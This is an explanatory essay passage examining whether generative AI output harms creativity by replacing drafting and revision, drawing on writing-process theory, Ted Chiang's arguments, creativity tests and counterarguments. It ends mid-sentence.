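# Does AI-generated work impair creativity by replacing drafting and revision?

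## How drafting and revising develop ideas

Generative AI produces text, images or other media from a user's instructions. It can deliver a finished-looking story or design within seconds, so people can complete a creative task without drafting and revising, when they would ordinarily try something, judge it and change it. Many writers, artists and teachers think that ideas form during this process, a view close to one the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has argued in an essay. If they are right, people who skip the process miss some of those ideas and may lose some of their ability to come up with them. Others doubt that people who use these tools skip much of the process, or that the part they skip matters.

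Two writers might each start with the idea of a woman clearing out her dead father's flat. The first writes a draft about grief and finds that the best lines belong to a neighbour who comes in only to return a spare key. She gives the neighbour more room in the second draft, and by the third the story is about something the neighbour knew about the father and the daughter did not. In the fourth, she cuts the opening two pages, which belonged to the old story. The second writer describes the premise to a large language model (LLM), a kind of generative AI that produces text, and gets back two thousand competent words. She renames the daughter, cuts a sentimental last paragraph and fixes some dialogue. Both writers revised, but drafting led the first to a story she had not thought of when she began. The second kept the subject the LLM gave her through all her changes.

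People disagree about whether that difference impairs creativity, and their arguments rely on accounts of creative work that are much older than generative AI.

### Planning, wording and reviewing

Linda Flower and John Hayes published a cognitive process theory of writing in 1981. Thomson (2026), in *the process of writing*, partly credits their paper for the common saying that writing is thinking. Flower and Hayes proposed three basic processes: planning, translating ideas into words, and reviewing. Their central claim is that any of these processes can start during any other, rather than following a fixed order. Writers can revise even before they have written anything down. A writer halfway through a sentence may also see that it contradicts the plan, replace the plan with a better one, and then write a different sentence.

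On this account, a plan is something like a guess, which the writer tests by putting it into words, or translating. The idea of the neighbour with the key came up during translating and then changed the plan. A writer who receives a complete text can still review it and plan her next request, but she does much less translating, so she makes fewer of the changes of plan that come from trying to say something and failing.

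There is some direct evidence of this shift. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who had just written a short opinion piece about social media with an AI tool. The tool ran on a version of GPT-3, an early LLM, and suggested text at the cursor whenever the writer paused for about two seconds. Interviewees said they went from asking what they thought to asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." However, the researchers deliberately made the suggestions one-sided and designed the interface to interrupt people. The task was also so short that it left little room for a second draft. In a larger set of comparable sessions, people writing without the tool took about four and a half minutes on average.

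Flower and Hayes's 1981 model is not a settled account of how writers think. It relied on writers who spoke their thoughts aloud while composing, which captures only the thoughts they are aware of. In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later removed planning and reviewing as separate processes, along with the "monitor" that had controlled switching between processes. The observation that writers go back and forth still holds, because it doesn't depend on how many separate processes the model includes.

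Writers also differ in how much they rely on revision. DePaul University's *What does it mean to revise?* reprints answers that Nancy Sommers collected for a 1980 study of student and experienced adult writers. One respondent takes the text apart and rebuilds it: "I find out which ideas can be developed and which should be dropped." Another likes to write by inspiration and, when inspired, sees no need to throw much out. If both describe themselves accurately, the first would lose much more than the second by starting from a ready-made draft.

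### Schön and the surprises of the material

Donald Schön, who studied how professionals such as architects, psychiatrists and jazz musicians work, used the term reflection-in-action for thinking about what one is doing while doing it, in a way that affects what one does next. Surprise triggers this kind of thinking. Schön and Bennett (1996), in *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, give the example of an architect who sketches how a building might sit on a slope. He draws the building's forms against the contours of the site and discovers that they don't fit the contours. He decides that the site is "screwy" and needs a geometry of its own, so he invents one and lays it over the drawing. His problem has changed from how to fit a building to the slope to what order to impose on the slope.

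Schön called the unexpected result "backtalk" and the change of problem "reframing." In a talk on design theory, Schön (1992) summarized the whole cycle as seeing, moving, and seeing again. The theory excludes the designer who merely copies out a design already complete in her head, a case Schön thought was rare.

Backtalk therefore depends on the maker having meant something. The sketch surprised the architect because he had expected the forms to fit. Someone who asks for a finished building may also be surprised by the result, but she learns less about her own idea from the surprise because she put so little of it into the request. Schön also points to a second possible loss, in the maker's ability to judge her own work. He looked for what he called a gyroscope in his doctoral students, meaning the ability to look at one's own work, perhaps a week later, and see that it is terrible. He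 thought this took years to develop. A person who rarely produces bad work of her own would presumably develop it more slowly, or develop it on other people's work, which may or may not be as good a training.

Schön did not think computers were the problem. With the sociologist Sherry Turkle, he studied two programs that engineering students used at MIT. McCavity was a tutor that could diagnose a student's weaknesses in statics and correct errors. Students found it boring and worked out how to get their homework answers from it. Growltiger was a design tool with no teaching purpose. A student drew a bridge or a beam, chose its materials and dimensions, and applied a load, and the program calculated how the structure would bend. The results baffled students, who could not see why a structure would get stiffer as they removed material. They went back to equations they had known only as symbols,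 then tried a new design.

Growltiger did all of the calculation, a large amount of labour, and the students still seem to have learned. On Schön's account, then, what matters is whether the student makes a move and has to deal with its result, not the labour itself. The evidence consists of interviews and observation, which can show how students worked but not how much more they learned.

This is why people on both sides of the dispute can cite him. *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025) summarises a research workshop at which Peter Dalsgaard argued that polished output may lead designers to tweak it instead of trying to understand the problem. Dalsgaard also suggested that fast prototyping could give designers more rounds of reflection-in-action. His concern about tweaking is a concern about fixation, which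 means staying close to an example already seen, and experiments can test for that.

### Preparation, incubation, insight, revision

The oldest of these accounts is *The Art of Thought* (1926) by the English social psychologist Graham Wallas, which The Marginalian's *The Art of Thought* (2013) quotes at length. Wallas described four stages. In preparation, the thinker investigates a problem from every direction. In incubation, the thinker leaves it alone while, Wallas believed, unconscious work continues. In illumination, an idea suddenly arrives, and in verification, the thinker tests it and gives it an exact form. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) calls the last two stages insight and revision, and credits the model to the mathematician Henri Poincaré, on whom Wallas drew. Poincaré insisted that inspiration supplies only starting points, and that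 the thinker must then consciously check them and work out their consequences.

A person who asks AI for a finished story a minute after thinking of the premise cuts preparation short and skips incubation. She can still revise the draft, but it did not come from an insight of her own.

How serious the loss of incubation is depends on why incubation helps, which psychologists dispute. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) reviews experiments in which people set a problem aside and concludes that they support unconscious work on the problem. Another review, *Creativity*, calls the reason unclear and lists simpler explanations, such as relaxation or forgetting a misleading example. If a break helps people forget a bad example, setting an AI draft aside for a day should help somewhat too, but if it helps through unconscious work, people probably need to have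 struggled with the problem first.

Wallas said that the stages constantly overlap, and that a poet exploring memories does not easily fit a scheme of problem and solution. Later researchers have not agreed even on the number of stages. *What Are the Stages of the Creative Process?* (Botella, Zenasni and Lubart, 2018) sets out twenty published models that divide the process differently, and identifies seventeen stages from interviews with 28 second-year students at a school of visual and graphic arts. Of these students, 26 talked about trials (sketches, notes and mock-ups), and eight talked about failing or starting over. One described spending another eight or ten hours on a finished piece after deciding it was ugly. The student said of resuming work, "it's still the same theme, but it's not the same idea."

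That statement clearly describes an idea changing as it is remade. But the evidence calls for caution because the interviews averaged ten minutes and the school's teachers inspect the notebooks to follow each student's train of thought. Students are likely to mention sketches when their teachers look for them.

Botella and colleagues distinguish two kinds of production, and this distinction is more useful than the count of stages. An artist may make sketches and drafts to find an idea, or make an object to carry out an idea she already has. Handing the second kind of work to AI might weaken her craft but would lose her few ideas, whereas handing over the sketches could lose her the idea itself. The two kinds look alike from the outside, and even the artist cannot always tell in advance which she is doing. The writer with four drafts, for example, believed at the start that she was carrying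 out a story about grief.

None of this research proves that every draft is necessary. Flower and Hayes listened to writers, Schön watched and interviewed professionals, and Wallas drew on his own observations and the testimony of famous thinkers. They described how people work, but none of them tested the same people on the same task with and without the middle steps. Even a practice that all good writers share can include a lot of wasted work, and some writers may have typed new drafts only because they had no other way to see an alternative.

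### What "impairs creativity" can mean

Psychologists usually consider a work creative when it is both original and suited to its purpose. The claim that AI impairs creativity may therefore mean that a person's finished work is less creative than it would have been without AI. It may also mean that different people's work becomes more alike, which is called homogenisation, or that a person develops less and so has fewer or poorer ideas of her own in later years.

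The quality of individual stories, the variety among them and the writers' skill can change independently. Suppose a thousand writers give the same LLM the premise about the flat, and each gets a better story than she would have written alone. If three hundred of the stories contain a neighbour with a key, someone reading one story still benefits, but someone reading an anthology gets less variety. The writers may also be no better at writing than before. A student could learn more from writing a clumsy fourth draft than from using the LLM's version, even if every judge preferred the LLM's. Researchers therefore can't conclude from better stories that students are learning, or from students' weaker skills that the stories were bad.

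### Tests and measures

Experiments on these questions often use the Alternate Uses Task, which measures divergent thinking, the production of many different ideas from one starting point. Participants list creative uses for a common object. Researchers then count the ideas (fluency) and score how original each one is. Kumar and colleagues gave people two minutes for each object, such as a tyre or a pair of pants, and suggested a makeshift flag as one use for the pants. They used a fine-tuned language model to score originality from 1 to 5. Its scores had a correlation of 0.81 with those of human raters, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

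The Remote Associates Test measures convergent thinking, which means narrowing possibilities to the one that fits best. The participant sees three words and looks for a fourth that goes with all of them. For *shelf*, *log* and *worm*, the answer is *book*. Each problem has one right answer, so the score is the share of problems solved.

Both tests are quick and easy to score, but they are very different from writing a story. Two minutes spent listing uses for a tyre leaves no time for incubation or what Schön would call reframing, and a writer choosing between two endings has no single correct answer to find. A change in these scores is better evidence about habits of thought than about whether someone can develop one idea over several weeks.

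To look for effects on the person, researchers add an unassisted test, a task participants do without AI after working with it. Kumar and colleagues had some participants complete three rounds with an LLM's help and others complete them alone. Everyone then played the computer game Snake for a minute as a distraction before working without help. If the groups differ in that last part, the earlier help had an effect that lasted at least a few minutes. Questionnaires can measure effects on creative self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can do creative work well.

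To assess stories, designs and other full works, most researchers use blind judges, who score each piece without knowing who made it or whether AI helped, since that knowledge could raise or lower the score. Researchers average the scores and usually check how closely the judges agree, because an average means little when the judges strongly disagree.

Researchers can measure the similarity between works with text embeddings. A program turns each text into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, so that texts with related meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 when they point the same way and falls towards 0 as they separate. Subtracting the cosine from 1 gives a distance, which is lower when the texts are more alike. Three stories form three pairs, and if their distances are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, the median is 0.5. Researchers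 can compute this median within one person's ideas or across many people's, but only the figure across people is relevant to homogenisation. Embeddings capture subject and wording better than tone or structure, so two stories may be a small distance apart and still read quite differently.

Finally, studies use different scales, and to compare them researchers convert results to a standardised effect size, often Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups (the pooled standard deviation), with a small correction for sample size:

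*g* = (mean of group A − mean of group B) ÷ pooled standard deviation × correction

In a hypothetical study, judges who don't know which writers used AI rate stories from 1 to 7. Thirty writers with AI average 4.5, thirty without it average 4.0, and the standard deviation in each group is 1.25. Dividing the difference of 0.5 by 1.25 gives 0.40, and multiplying by the small-sample correction, about 0.987 for sixty people, gives a *g* of 0.39. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.39 means that a random story from the AI group would score higher than a random story from the other group about 61 times in 100, compared with 50 if the groups did not differ. A negative *g* would mean that the AI group scored lower. The spread of scores affects *g* as much as the gap between the averages does. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the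 same half-point difference would give a *g* of nearly 1.

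## The case that skipping drafts stunts creative development

People who think AI-generated work stunts creative development usually argue that makers find out what they mean by making small decisions as they work. A finished AI output, they say, comes with most of those decisions made, and the maker makes any later changes in response to a form that already exists. They also argue that judgment grows through making such decisions, so someone who makes fewer of them gets less practice and eventually has poorer ideas of their own. Ted Chiang is the best-known defender of this view, but parts of it are much older than generative AI.

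### Finding out by deciding

In *Making Meaning Clear* (1981), written for teachers of basic writing, Donald Murray, who had won a Pulitzer Prize for editorials, thought that writers usually discover their meaning through "hundreds of small decisions," each of which makes them reconsider others. One of his novels started as a series of articles. He might draft a hundred titles for a single piece because each was a way of discovering what the piece meant.

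Murray also noticed that a writer's syntax often breaks down just where a new meaning is starting to emerge. Suppose the writer of the story about the flat gets as far as "The neighbour had kept the key all these years in case" and can't finish because she doesn't know in case of what. If she stays with the sentence, she may find out what the neighbour knew about the father, and that turns out to be her story. An editor could repair the sentence in seconds by ending it after "years," and the question would disappear. Murray complained that editors and teachers "kidnap the first draft" by correcting it to fit their own idea of what it should mean before the writer has discovered her meaning.

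He added that the awkward new meaning may not lead to anything. Many sentences break down because the writer is tired. He claims only that she has to understand a meaning before she can reject it, and that an early repair to the sentence prevents this.

An LLM's draft contains few broken sentences. A post on the blog Conversable Economist (August 2026) applies Murray's remark to such drafts and asks how a writer can tell what still needs work when the syntax is already correct. According to the post, many students respond to comments on their own drafts by changing only the word in question. Those students were not discovering much through revision, so they may lose less by skipping it than Murray's account suggests.

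Chiang (2023), in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, describes a first draft as "an original idea expressed poorly." He says the writer is vaguely dissatisfied with the gap between what the draft says and what she wants it to say, and that this dissatisfaction guides her rewriting. Someone who starts from an LLM's text may dislike it too, but because the text was never her own attempt at the idea, she learns less about what she meant from disliking it.

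Saharan, Saharan and colleagues (2026), in *What We Risk Losing When Creating Gets Easy*, make the same case for visual work. In their example, a designer sketches a layout, redraws it and tries something unfamiliar. When the layout doesn't quite work, she sees something about the problem that she hadn't understood. They call this resistance "friction" and consider it part of the work, though a software company might see it as something to remove. Schön would have called it backtalk. Their position paper draws mainly on their experience practising and teaching visual communication, and on other people's studies.

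### Ten thousand choices against a hundred

Chiang (2024), in *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, roughly estimates how many choices a writer gives up by having an LLM produce a finished story. He proposes that art results from making many choices. A writer chooses almost every word, so a 10,000-word story takes on the order of 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt contains about 100. If an LLM turns that prompt into the story, it has to fill in the other 99 percent. Chiang thought it could do so by averaging what other writers have done, which produces bland text, or by imitating one writer, which produces derivative text.

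Chiang thinks the artistry of fiction lies in how the large and small choices affect each other. In the story about the flat, for example, a few good lines for a minor character changed what the whole story was about. He therefore doesn't accept that the hundred choices in the prompt are the ones that count, even if they settle the premise, the characters and the ending. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a thriller with one that means the same and still have an equally entertaining book. Novelists often meet people who offer them an idea for a novel in exchange for half the proceeds, and he thinks these people see the sentences as a nuisance rather than a fundamental part of the storytelling.

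The count of choices is crude, as Chiang says. After "in spite," a writer hardly chooses "of," and a single decision to tell the story from the neighbour's point of view affects thousands of words. A user can also make choices outside the prompt, by rejecting outputs and asking again. But selection alone gives weak control. Picking one picture out of 5,000 gives only about as much information as answering twelve yes-or-no questions, which can distinguish 4,096 cases.

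Chiang's example of someone who did more is the film director Bennett Miller, who generated over 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, an early image generator, to arrive at the twenty he exhibited. Miller wrote detailed prompts and had the program revise its images repeatedly. Chiang allows that someone who used tens of thousands of words over many sessions to control an image this finely would deserve to be called an artist. He therefore objects to tools that produce large outputs from small inputs. He expects companies to keep selling such tools because few customers want one that takes months to produce an image. This forecast about products could be wrong even if he is right about choices.

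He sees less room for a good writing tool. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), written answers that followed his talk there in March, he observes that a filmmaker's budget limits what she can make, but a writer can do much the same work with a pencil as with a word processor. A writer works in sentences, and he can't picture a technology that would give her more control over them.

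Chiang does accept AI for brainstorming. In an interview in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025), he recalled that Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by throwing coins to consult the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Dick still had to write the novel, and the coins did not make him any faster. Chiang has no creative objection to writers using AI the same way, to prompt their own writing.

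Much of the debate over Chiang's 2024 essay was about what counts as art. Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, replied within a week that AI art is real, though not revolutionary. The argument about creative development doesn't depend on the claim in Chiang's title. Even if the 10,000-word story is art, the person who wrote the prompt may have missed what she would have learned by writing the story herself.

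Leon Furze, who has taught writing for almost two decades, wrote *The Myth of the AI First Draft* (2024) in response to the popular suggestion that students let AI write the first draft and then improve it. He compares this to having a friend write the draft, which no writing teacher he has met would assign except to teach editing. Furze argues that a bad first draft is useful because it gets tangled thoughts out of the writer's head and shows her the gaps in what she knows. An AI draft may be just as bad without doing either. He says that students who start from one "skip 90% of that work," though the figure is his opinion rather than a measurement.

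He dictated the post on a long run, used software to transcribe the recording, and tidied the transcript with ChatGPT and another LLM. This fits his argument, because he had tried to say what he thought before he used the LLMs. It also suggests that a first attempt can be spoken instead of written.

### Changing what already exists

In the margins of their paper, Saharan and colleagues include a debate between two imaginary characters, an Enthusiast and a Skeptic. The Enthusiast argues that few people who use these tools seriously accept the first output. They reject it, change the prompt and try again, sometimes dozens of times. The Skeptic answers that each new round still responds to something "already formed and committed to a logic."

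The Skeptic adds that a prompt puts an idea into words, outside the medium of the work. A designer who types "more tension between the headline and the photograph" must already know that she wants tension, which she might otherwise have discovered by moving the headline around the page. The contrast is weaker for writers, since prompts and stories both consist of words. Still, an instruction about a scene is not part of the story, just as a description of a layout is not part of the layout, and a writer can give one without discovering which sentence she can't finish. The Enthusiast thinks that people often do their thinking when they have to say what they want. The authors accept this as one kind of thinking but deny that it can replace working on the material.

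The polish of AI images may make the problem worse, which is why Dalsgaard worries about tweaking. A designer can see that a rough sketch is unfinished, so she tends to question the whole arrangement, but when the same arrangement appears in a photorealistic picture, she tends to adjust details such as the lighting. Harvard Design Magazine's *Fixation by Design* notes that AI images carry much more authority than the rough sketches used in older research on fixation, and that a designer may never notice herself deciding to go along with one.

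Dalsgaard does not think this has to happen. Tankelevitch and colleagues report that he also calls generative AI tools "instruments of inquiry" that can change how a designer sees a problem. He thinks the effect depends on the designer's skill and approach. A designer who knows where a program tends to fail can even use those failures deliberately. So his worry is about a habit that polished output encourages, which a designer could resist.

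There is some evidence that early suggestions persist through later changes. Bhat and colleagues analysed 1,291 writing sessions with a GPT-3 assistant and interviewed writers who had used a similar one. Topics in the assistant's suggestions were more likely to appear in the finished piece, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. The interviewed writers had elaborated on suggested ideas in their own words and felt in full control because they could always edit the result. Being able to edit a text therefore does not guarantee that a writer will change its direction. The effect may be smaller with a more neutral assistant that waits for a request.

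In *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, Wang (2026) considers a case that is harder to answer because the AI's contribution is correct and the writer understands it. A researcher has written, "The proposed mechanism explains the recurrence," but her evidence shows only that an outcome recurred. To fix the sentence, she goes back to notes in which she grouped several reports under the heading "persistence through change." In some of the reports, the same outcome recurred after a change in procedure. In another, the process continued but its outcome changed. She can't say what the reports have in common when she asks an LLM for a revision. It returns a sound one that keeps the recurrence and drops the claim about its cause, and she agrees with it and moves on.

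If she had kept struggling, she might have thought of a new explanation, in which a process adjusts to changes in procedure and so preserves its outcome, and the odd report shows where the adjustment fails. Or she might have concluded that the reports did not belong together, which would also have been worth knowing. Instead, she asks the LLM to find more procedures under which the outcome recurred, and the answer correctly leaves out the odd report because the outcome did not recur in it. Wang calls this early epistemic settlement. The researcher cannot weigh the lost explanation against the time she saves, because she has not thought of it.

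Wang's version of the argument does not depend on AI text being poor. It would get stronger as models improve, because the researcher would have gone back to her notes if the answer had been clumsy. A critic might expect Chiang's case to weaken, since he called LLM fiction "terrible" in August 2024.

Writers without AI also stop when a passage is good enough, and a teacher could have supplied the same correction. Wang replies that an LLM is available at every difficulty, and that each accepted answer helps determine what the writer asks next. This is a fair answer about teachers, but it leaves out the hour saved, which the researcher might spend on a different difficulty that leads to a better idea. A constructed example can show that a loss is possible, but not how often it happens or whether gains outweigh it.

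### Practice and judgment

So far the argument concerns one piece of work. To extend it to a person's creative development, its defenders must add that working through the decisions in drafting trains judgment. Saharan and colleagues define judgment as a largely tacit ability to tell what a work needs when no rule gives the answer. In their example, a designer acquires it gradually as she learns, over many sketches, to see which lines work.

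Chiang argued in 2023 that even unoriginal work counts as practice. Every writer produces a lot of it before writing anything original, and learns how prose conveys meaning by spending hours choosing words and rearranging sentences. In his view, students who never write unoriginal essays will not gain the skill to write original ones. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a paper on teaching writing, likewise concludes that students who outsource the difficult work may complete the task without developing as writers.

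At Princeton, Chiang compared a student to an athlete who does not yet know her sport. Her professors don't know it either, but they know that strength training will help, and he described essay writing as strength training for the brain. Using ChatGPT for it, he said, is "like bringing a forklift into the weight room." He told Ogunnaike (2025), in *AI and art in college settings*, that physical training shows results within weeks but cognitive training may take months or years. According to Meng, a student journalist, Chiang claimed in a talk at Columbia University in April 2026 that people who use AI to produce fiction or paintings erode their ability to recognise what self-expression entails.

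The claim that AI erodes existing skill goes much further than the claim that it deprives people of practice. A student who skips drafting only fails to improve, like someone who skips the weight room, but an experienced novelist would have to lose skill she already has. The weight-room analogy also holds only if a person using AI makes no effort. Someone who questions an output, rejects it and explains what she wanted is making an effort, though it may make her better at using the program and no better at writing.

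### What the argument assumes

Some of the argument rests on observation. Experienced makers report finding ideas while drafting, and a short prompt leaves most of a long story unspecified. But the makers' reports are biased, because people who gain a lot from drafting are more likely to become writers and to teach the method. People who gave up an idea because drafting was too slow or too hard seldom write about revision, so nobody counts the ideas they abandoned.

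The argument that skipping drafts stunts creative development assumes that people must produce material themselves to learn from it. But a minor character in an LLM's draft, such as a neighbour with a key, could also catch a writer's attention, and she could discard the rest and write a story about him. Film directors and magazine editors develop judgment while other people make most of the small choices. Tankelevitch and colleagues suggest that some people work like sculptors, who shape material directly, and others like miners, who sift through it for something valuable. The argument applies better to people who work like sculptors.

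Cao (2026), in *What Makes Creation Human*, rejects counting steps altogether, because a person can write many prompts, regenerate repeatedly and choose the final version while staying mostly within the possibilities the system offered. Cao instead asks whether her reasons can change as the work proceeds, whether she reflects on them, whether they affect what happens next, and whether she can still refuse the system's default direction. By that test, the writer who renames the daughter and trims the last paragraph contributes little. One who notices the neighbour in the LLM's draft, sees why he matters and has the story rebuilt around him contributes much more, possibly with fewer edits.

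Cao's paper sets out conditions for authorship and doesn't measure learning. But those conditions suggest that what a maker may lose is the development of their reasons for the work, more than the number of choices they make. If someone's reasons keep developing while the AI does the typing, the fact that they make fewer choices is little reason to expect harm.

### Routine work

Chiang doesn't claim that every email embodies thousands of choices. He says some writing "simply needs to exist," for example to satisfy a bureaucracy, and he doesn't blame people for using whatever tools speed it up, though he fears that demand for such documents will grow as they become easier to produce. But in the interview with Erickson, he extended his argument to good work in any field and said that a professor should have thought about every sentence in a paper.

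Botella and colleagues' distinction between finding an idea and carrying it out is a better guide to when skipping drafts matters than whether the work is art or routine. Wang accepts that an LLM can help a writer find words for a relation she already understands, but objects to it giving her the answer while she is still working the relation out. A landlord's notice about the water supply would seldom raise this problem, but a quarterly report might if its writer doesn't yet understand why sales fell.

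The same document can also be routine for one person and practice for another. A first-year student may need to write an essay on *Hamlet* even though nobody needs another one. An experienced analyst might safely have AI write a report that would have taught a new colleague how to read the figures. Furze doubts that writing is usually the best way to check what students know, which complicates the case for essays. If students can work out their thoughts by talking, some could skip the written draft and lose little.

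### Three predictions

Researchers can test three predictions of this argument. The first is that seeing AI output early narrows a person's ideas. People who see a finished example before making their own attempt should produce fewer or less varied ideas, or ideas closer to the example, than people who start without one. If both groups explore equally widely, an existing form constrains later changes less than Saharan and colleagues think.

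The second claim is that editing an AI draft does not replace composing. If so, people who edit a supplied draft should change their plans less and produce less creative work than people who write their own, given the same task and time. Saharan and colleagues cite an experiment by McGuire and colleagues (2024) in which editors did worse, except when the researchers framed the task as co-creation, in which the person and the AI make the work together.

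The third claim is that regular users develop less. If so, long-term users should do worse on unassisted tests than similar people who have not relied on AI, or at least improve more slowly. This is the hardest of the three claims to test. Heavy users may have differed from other people before they started using AI, so a fair comparison needs random assignment or good baseline measurements. And if Chiang is right that cognitive training takes months or years to show results, finding no difference after an hour is very weak evidence against this claim.

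## The case that AI changes iteration without ending it

People who disagree with Chiang mostly accept that ideas develop through repeated attempts. Some reply that serious users of AI still make repeated attempts, by prompting, rejecting, combining and revising. Others say that AI makes drafts easier to produce, so people can try more versions of an idea, and people who could not have produced a version at all now can. A third group thinks that AI can do harm, but only when it takes over certain steps. One of these replies could be right even if another is wrong, since a tool could help many more people produce work and still teach them very little.

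### Rejecting a hundred thousand images

Bennett Miller, the film director whom Chiang would count as an artist, came to DALL-E while making a documentary about technology. OpenAI invited him to test an early version in 2021, according to Artdaily's *Gagosian presents new works by Bennett Miller in Paris*. He told Artnet News that he began with a "guessing game type search" and that it turned into an almost collaborative process. Chiang puts the number of images Miller generated at more than 100,000, while Business Insider's *'Moneyball' director Bennett Miller's AI art is on display now* (2023) puts it at more than 20,000. Even on the lower figure, Miller rejected about a thousand images for each of the twenty he exhibited.

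Boucher, in *Yes, AI makes "Art"*, answers that this sounds like an awful lot of choices. Chiang would agree, and Miller's example shows that people working with AI don't have to accept the first output. It doesn't show that many people work like Miller, or that they could. Miller has said that he couldn't get comparable results from later releases of DALL-E, and Jebb (2025), in *By 'giving space' to generative AI*, reported that Miller's images came from a "primordial" version of the program. Chiang suspects that Miller had made the program do something its makers never intended.

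In *Protosampling*, Guo, Fitzmaurice and colleagues (2026) describe similar habits in design and film work. They use the term "protosampling" for a way of working in which collecting references and making trial versions merge, because a designer can now generate a reference as easily as find one. One team member needed more than 600 generations to make a few seconds of animation, and the team reports generating over 100,000 images with models on its own computers. The team also built Atelier, a digital canvas that holds found and generated images side by side, and watched five creative professionals use it in four-hour sessions.

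One of the five, a set designer, wanted a brick made of clothing scraps. Seeing images she disliked helped her realize that she wanted a "scrapped brick" rather than a "patchwork brick," which she would have to build differently. Schön might have called this backtalk, although she hadn't drawn the images. So people can work out what they want by seeing what they dislike, even in something they didn't make, at least when they already have a fairly definite wish. Another participant said that accepting and rejecting variations, and picking a direction from them, gave a sense of ownership.

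The study had only five participants, all of whom had used generative AI before, and the researchers work for the design-software company Autodesk and were watching people use their own tool. They acknowledge that much of what people generate is scrap, and that there is so much of it that people can lose sight of what they wanted. The set designer asked herself whether an image was right "or is this just exciting?" People who cut and glue by hand eventually get tired and stop, but they may generate images for a long time without noticing.

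### Sixty yes-or-no decisions

Repeated selection can add a lot to a prompt. Suppose the writer with the premise about the flat asks an LLM for eight drafts, picks one, asks for eight variations on it, and continues for twenty rounds in all. Each pick is equivalent to three yes-or-no decisions, because three such decisions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible outcomes. Her twenty picks are therefore equivalent to sixty decisions, enough to distinguish more than a billion billion different sequences of picks. If she had asked for all 160 drafts at once and picked the best, her choice would have been equivalent to only about seven.

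Counting only the hundred words of her prompt therefore misses some of her choices, and another round gives her far more control than a bigger batch. But sixty yes-or-no decisions is still small compared with Chiang's estimate for a story. A writer choosing among eight plausible words at every point in a 10,000-word story would make the equivalent of 30,000 such decisions.

Sixty is also a maximum, since it assumes that the writer notices how the eight drafts differ and might have picked any of them. Selecting is also different from inventing. If none of the drafts includes a neighbour with a key, he will enter the story only if she thinks of him or a later variation includes him. Someone who picked each draft by rolling an eight-sided die would also settle sixty decisions, without developing any idea. The illustration is therefore a reply to Chiang's arithmetic, but it doesn't show what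 people learn by choosing.

### Fewer choices, or different ones

Wong thinks art shouldn't be judged by the number of choices behind it. He points to a famous collage whose maker dropped strips of paper and pasted them where they landed, and to Salvador Dalí, who fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. The French art establishment once ridiculed Manet and Monet because their paintings took less effort than academic realism. Wong concludes that artists can give up much of their control without having less vision. He also sees many uses of AI between asking for a finished work and working without AI. An LLM can play a character for a novelist, an image generator can show a painter colour schemes, and a mistake by either can give someone a starting point.

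Those uses leave plenty of iteration to the artist. The historical examples are less informative about creative development. Dalí could already draw superbly when he began using a gun to make lithographs, so his lithographs are a poor guide to how someone who starts with that method would develop.

Tim O'Reilly (2026), in *Writing with AI*, calls AI a medium, like painting or photography. A photographer makes far fewer decisions than a painter who places every brushstroke, but photography still became an art as people found out what they could do with a camera. He compares most AI writing today to the first films, which were filmed stage plays. Downes (2026), in a comment on the essay, also titled *Writing with AI*, accepts that this may be true but adds that writing with AI produces something different from writing without it. Using AI also changes what the writer learns, just as taking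 photographs gave photographers an eye for light and framing but didn't teach them to paint.

O'Reilly also argues that the length of a prompt doesn't show how much reading and thinking led to it. Bob Dylan claimed to have written "Blowin' in the Wind" in ten minutes, while Leonard Cohen reworked "Hallelujah" for years. But Dylan could presumably write that quickly because he already knew and had written so many songs, and Chiang is worried about people who never get that practice.

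The essay is most useful where its author, who founded the technology publisher O'Reilly Media, describes how he wrote it. He gave Claude, Anthropic's LLM, 300 words of loose thoughts, and it returned a 660-word draft that mostly restated them more cleanly. When he asked for fact-checking and ways to make the draft more concrete, Claude suggested that he discuss Chiang's essay, which he had read and forgotten. He thinks Claude supplied 40 or 50 of the finished essay's roughly 3,000 words. He suspects that the essay took him considerably longer than it would have without AI. He compares working this way to riding a pedal-assist electric bicycle, on which the rider goes further the more effort she puts in, but he concedes that AI also has a "no-pedal" mode. He uses something close to that mode for meeting notes, and is happy to call ChatGPT their author.

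His essay shows that a writer can use AI heavily and still draft and revise. But he left less than 2 percent of the words to Claude and put his own thoughts down before it wrote anything, much as Furze did on his run, so Chiang could approve of nearly all of this process.

The writing researchers Anson and Cole (2026), in *Generative AI Does All the Work for the Writer*, reject the belief in their title and argue that such tools often create more work. They asked ChatGPT for an advertisement for a used ten-speed bike. It left blanks for the brand, frame size and price, and listed a kickstand and regular servicing with no basis for either. The seller would have to correct all this and then decide what kind of advertisement she wanted. On eBay she might need only one line with the year, condition and price, whereas in a local newspaper she might say that the family was sad to see the bike go.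 Anson and Cole also think that designing a good prompt often takes as long as writing from scratch.

Anson and Cole draw on their own experience and on analyses of people using ChatGPT, but they work through only the example of the bike seller and give no timings. A seller who supplied the details at the start, or an LLM that asked for them, would avoid much of the work. The extra work also may not develop anyone's ideas. Deleting a mention of a kickstand teaches the seller nothing, though deciding whether she is offering a bargain or a beloved family bike might. Anson and Cole also warn that novices run a greater risk, because people must already write well to see what is wrong with the output. If so, novices still have to learn to write well, and Chiang would say that they do it by writing.

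### More attempts, and more people making them

The economist Johan Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, gives the clearest account of what cheap drafts are good for. He treats scholarly writing as a search among possible versions of an argument. If an author has *B* hours, and each version takes *c*ᵥ hours to produce and *c*ₛ hours to check, the number she can examine is

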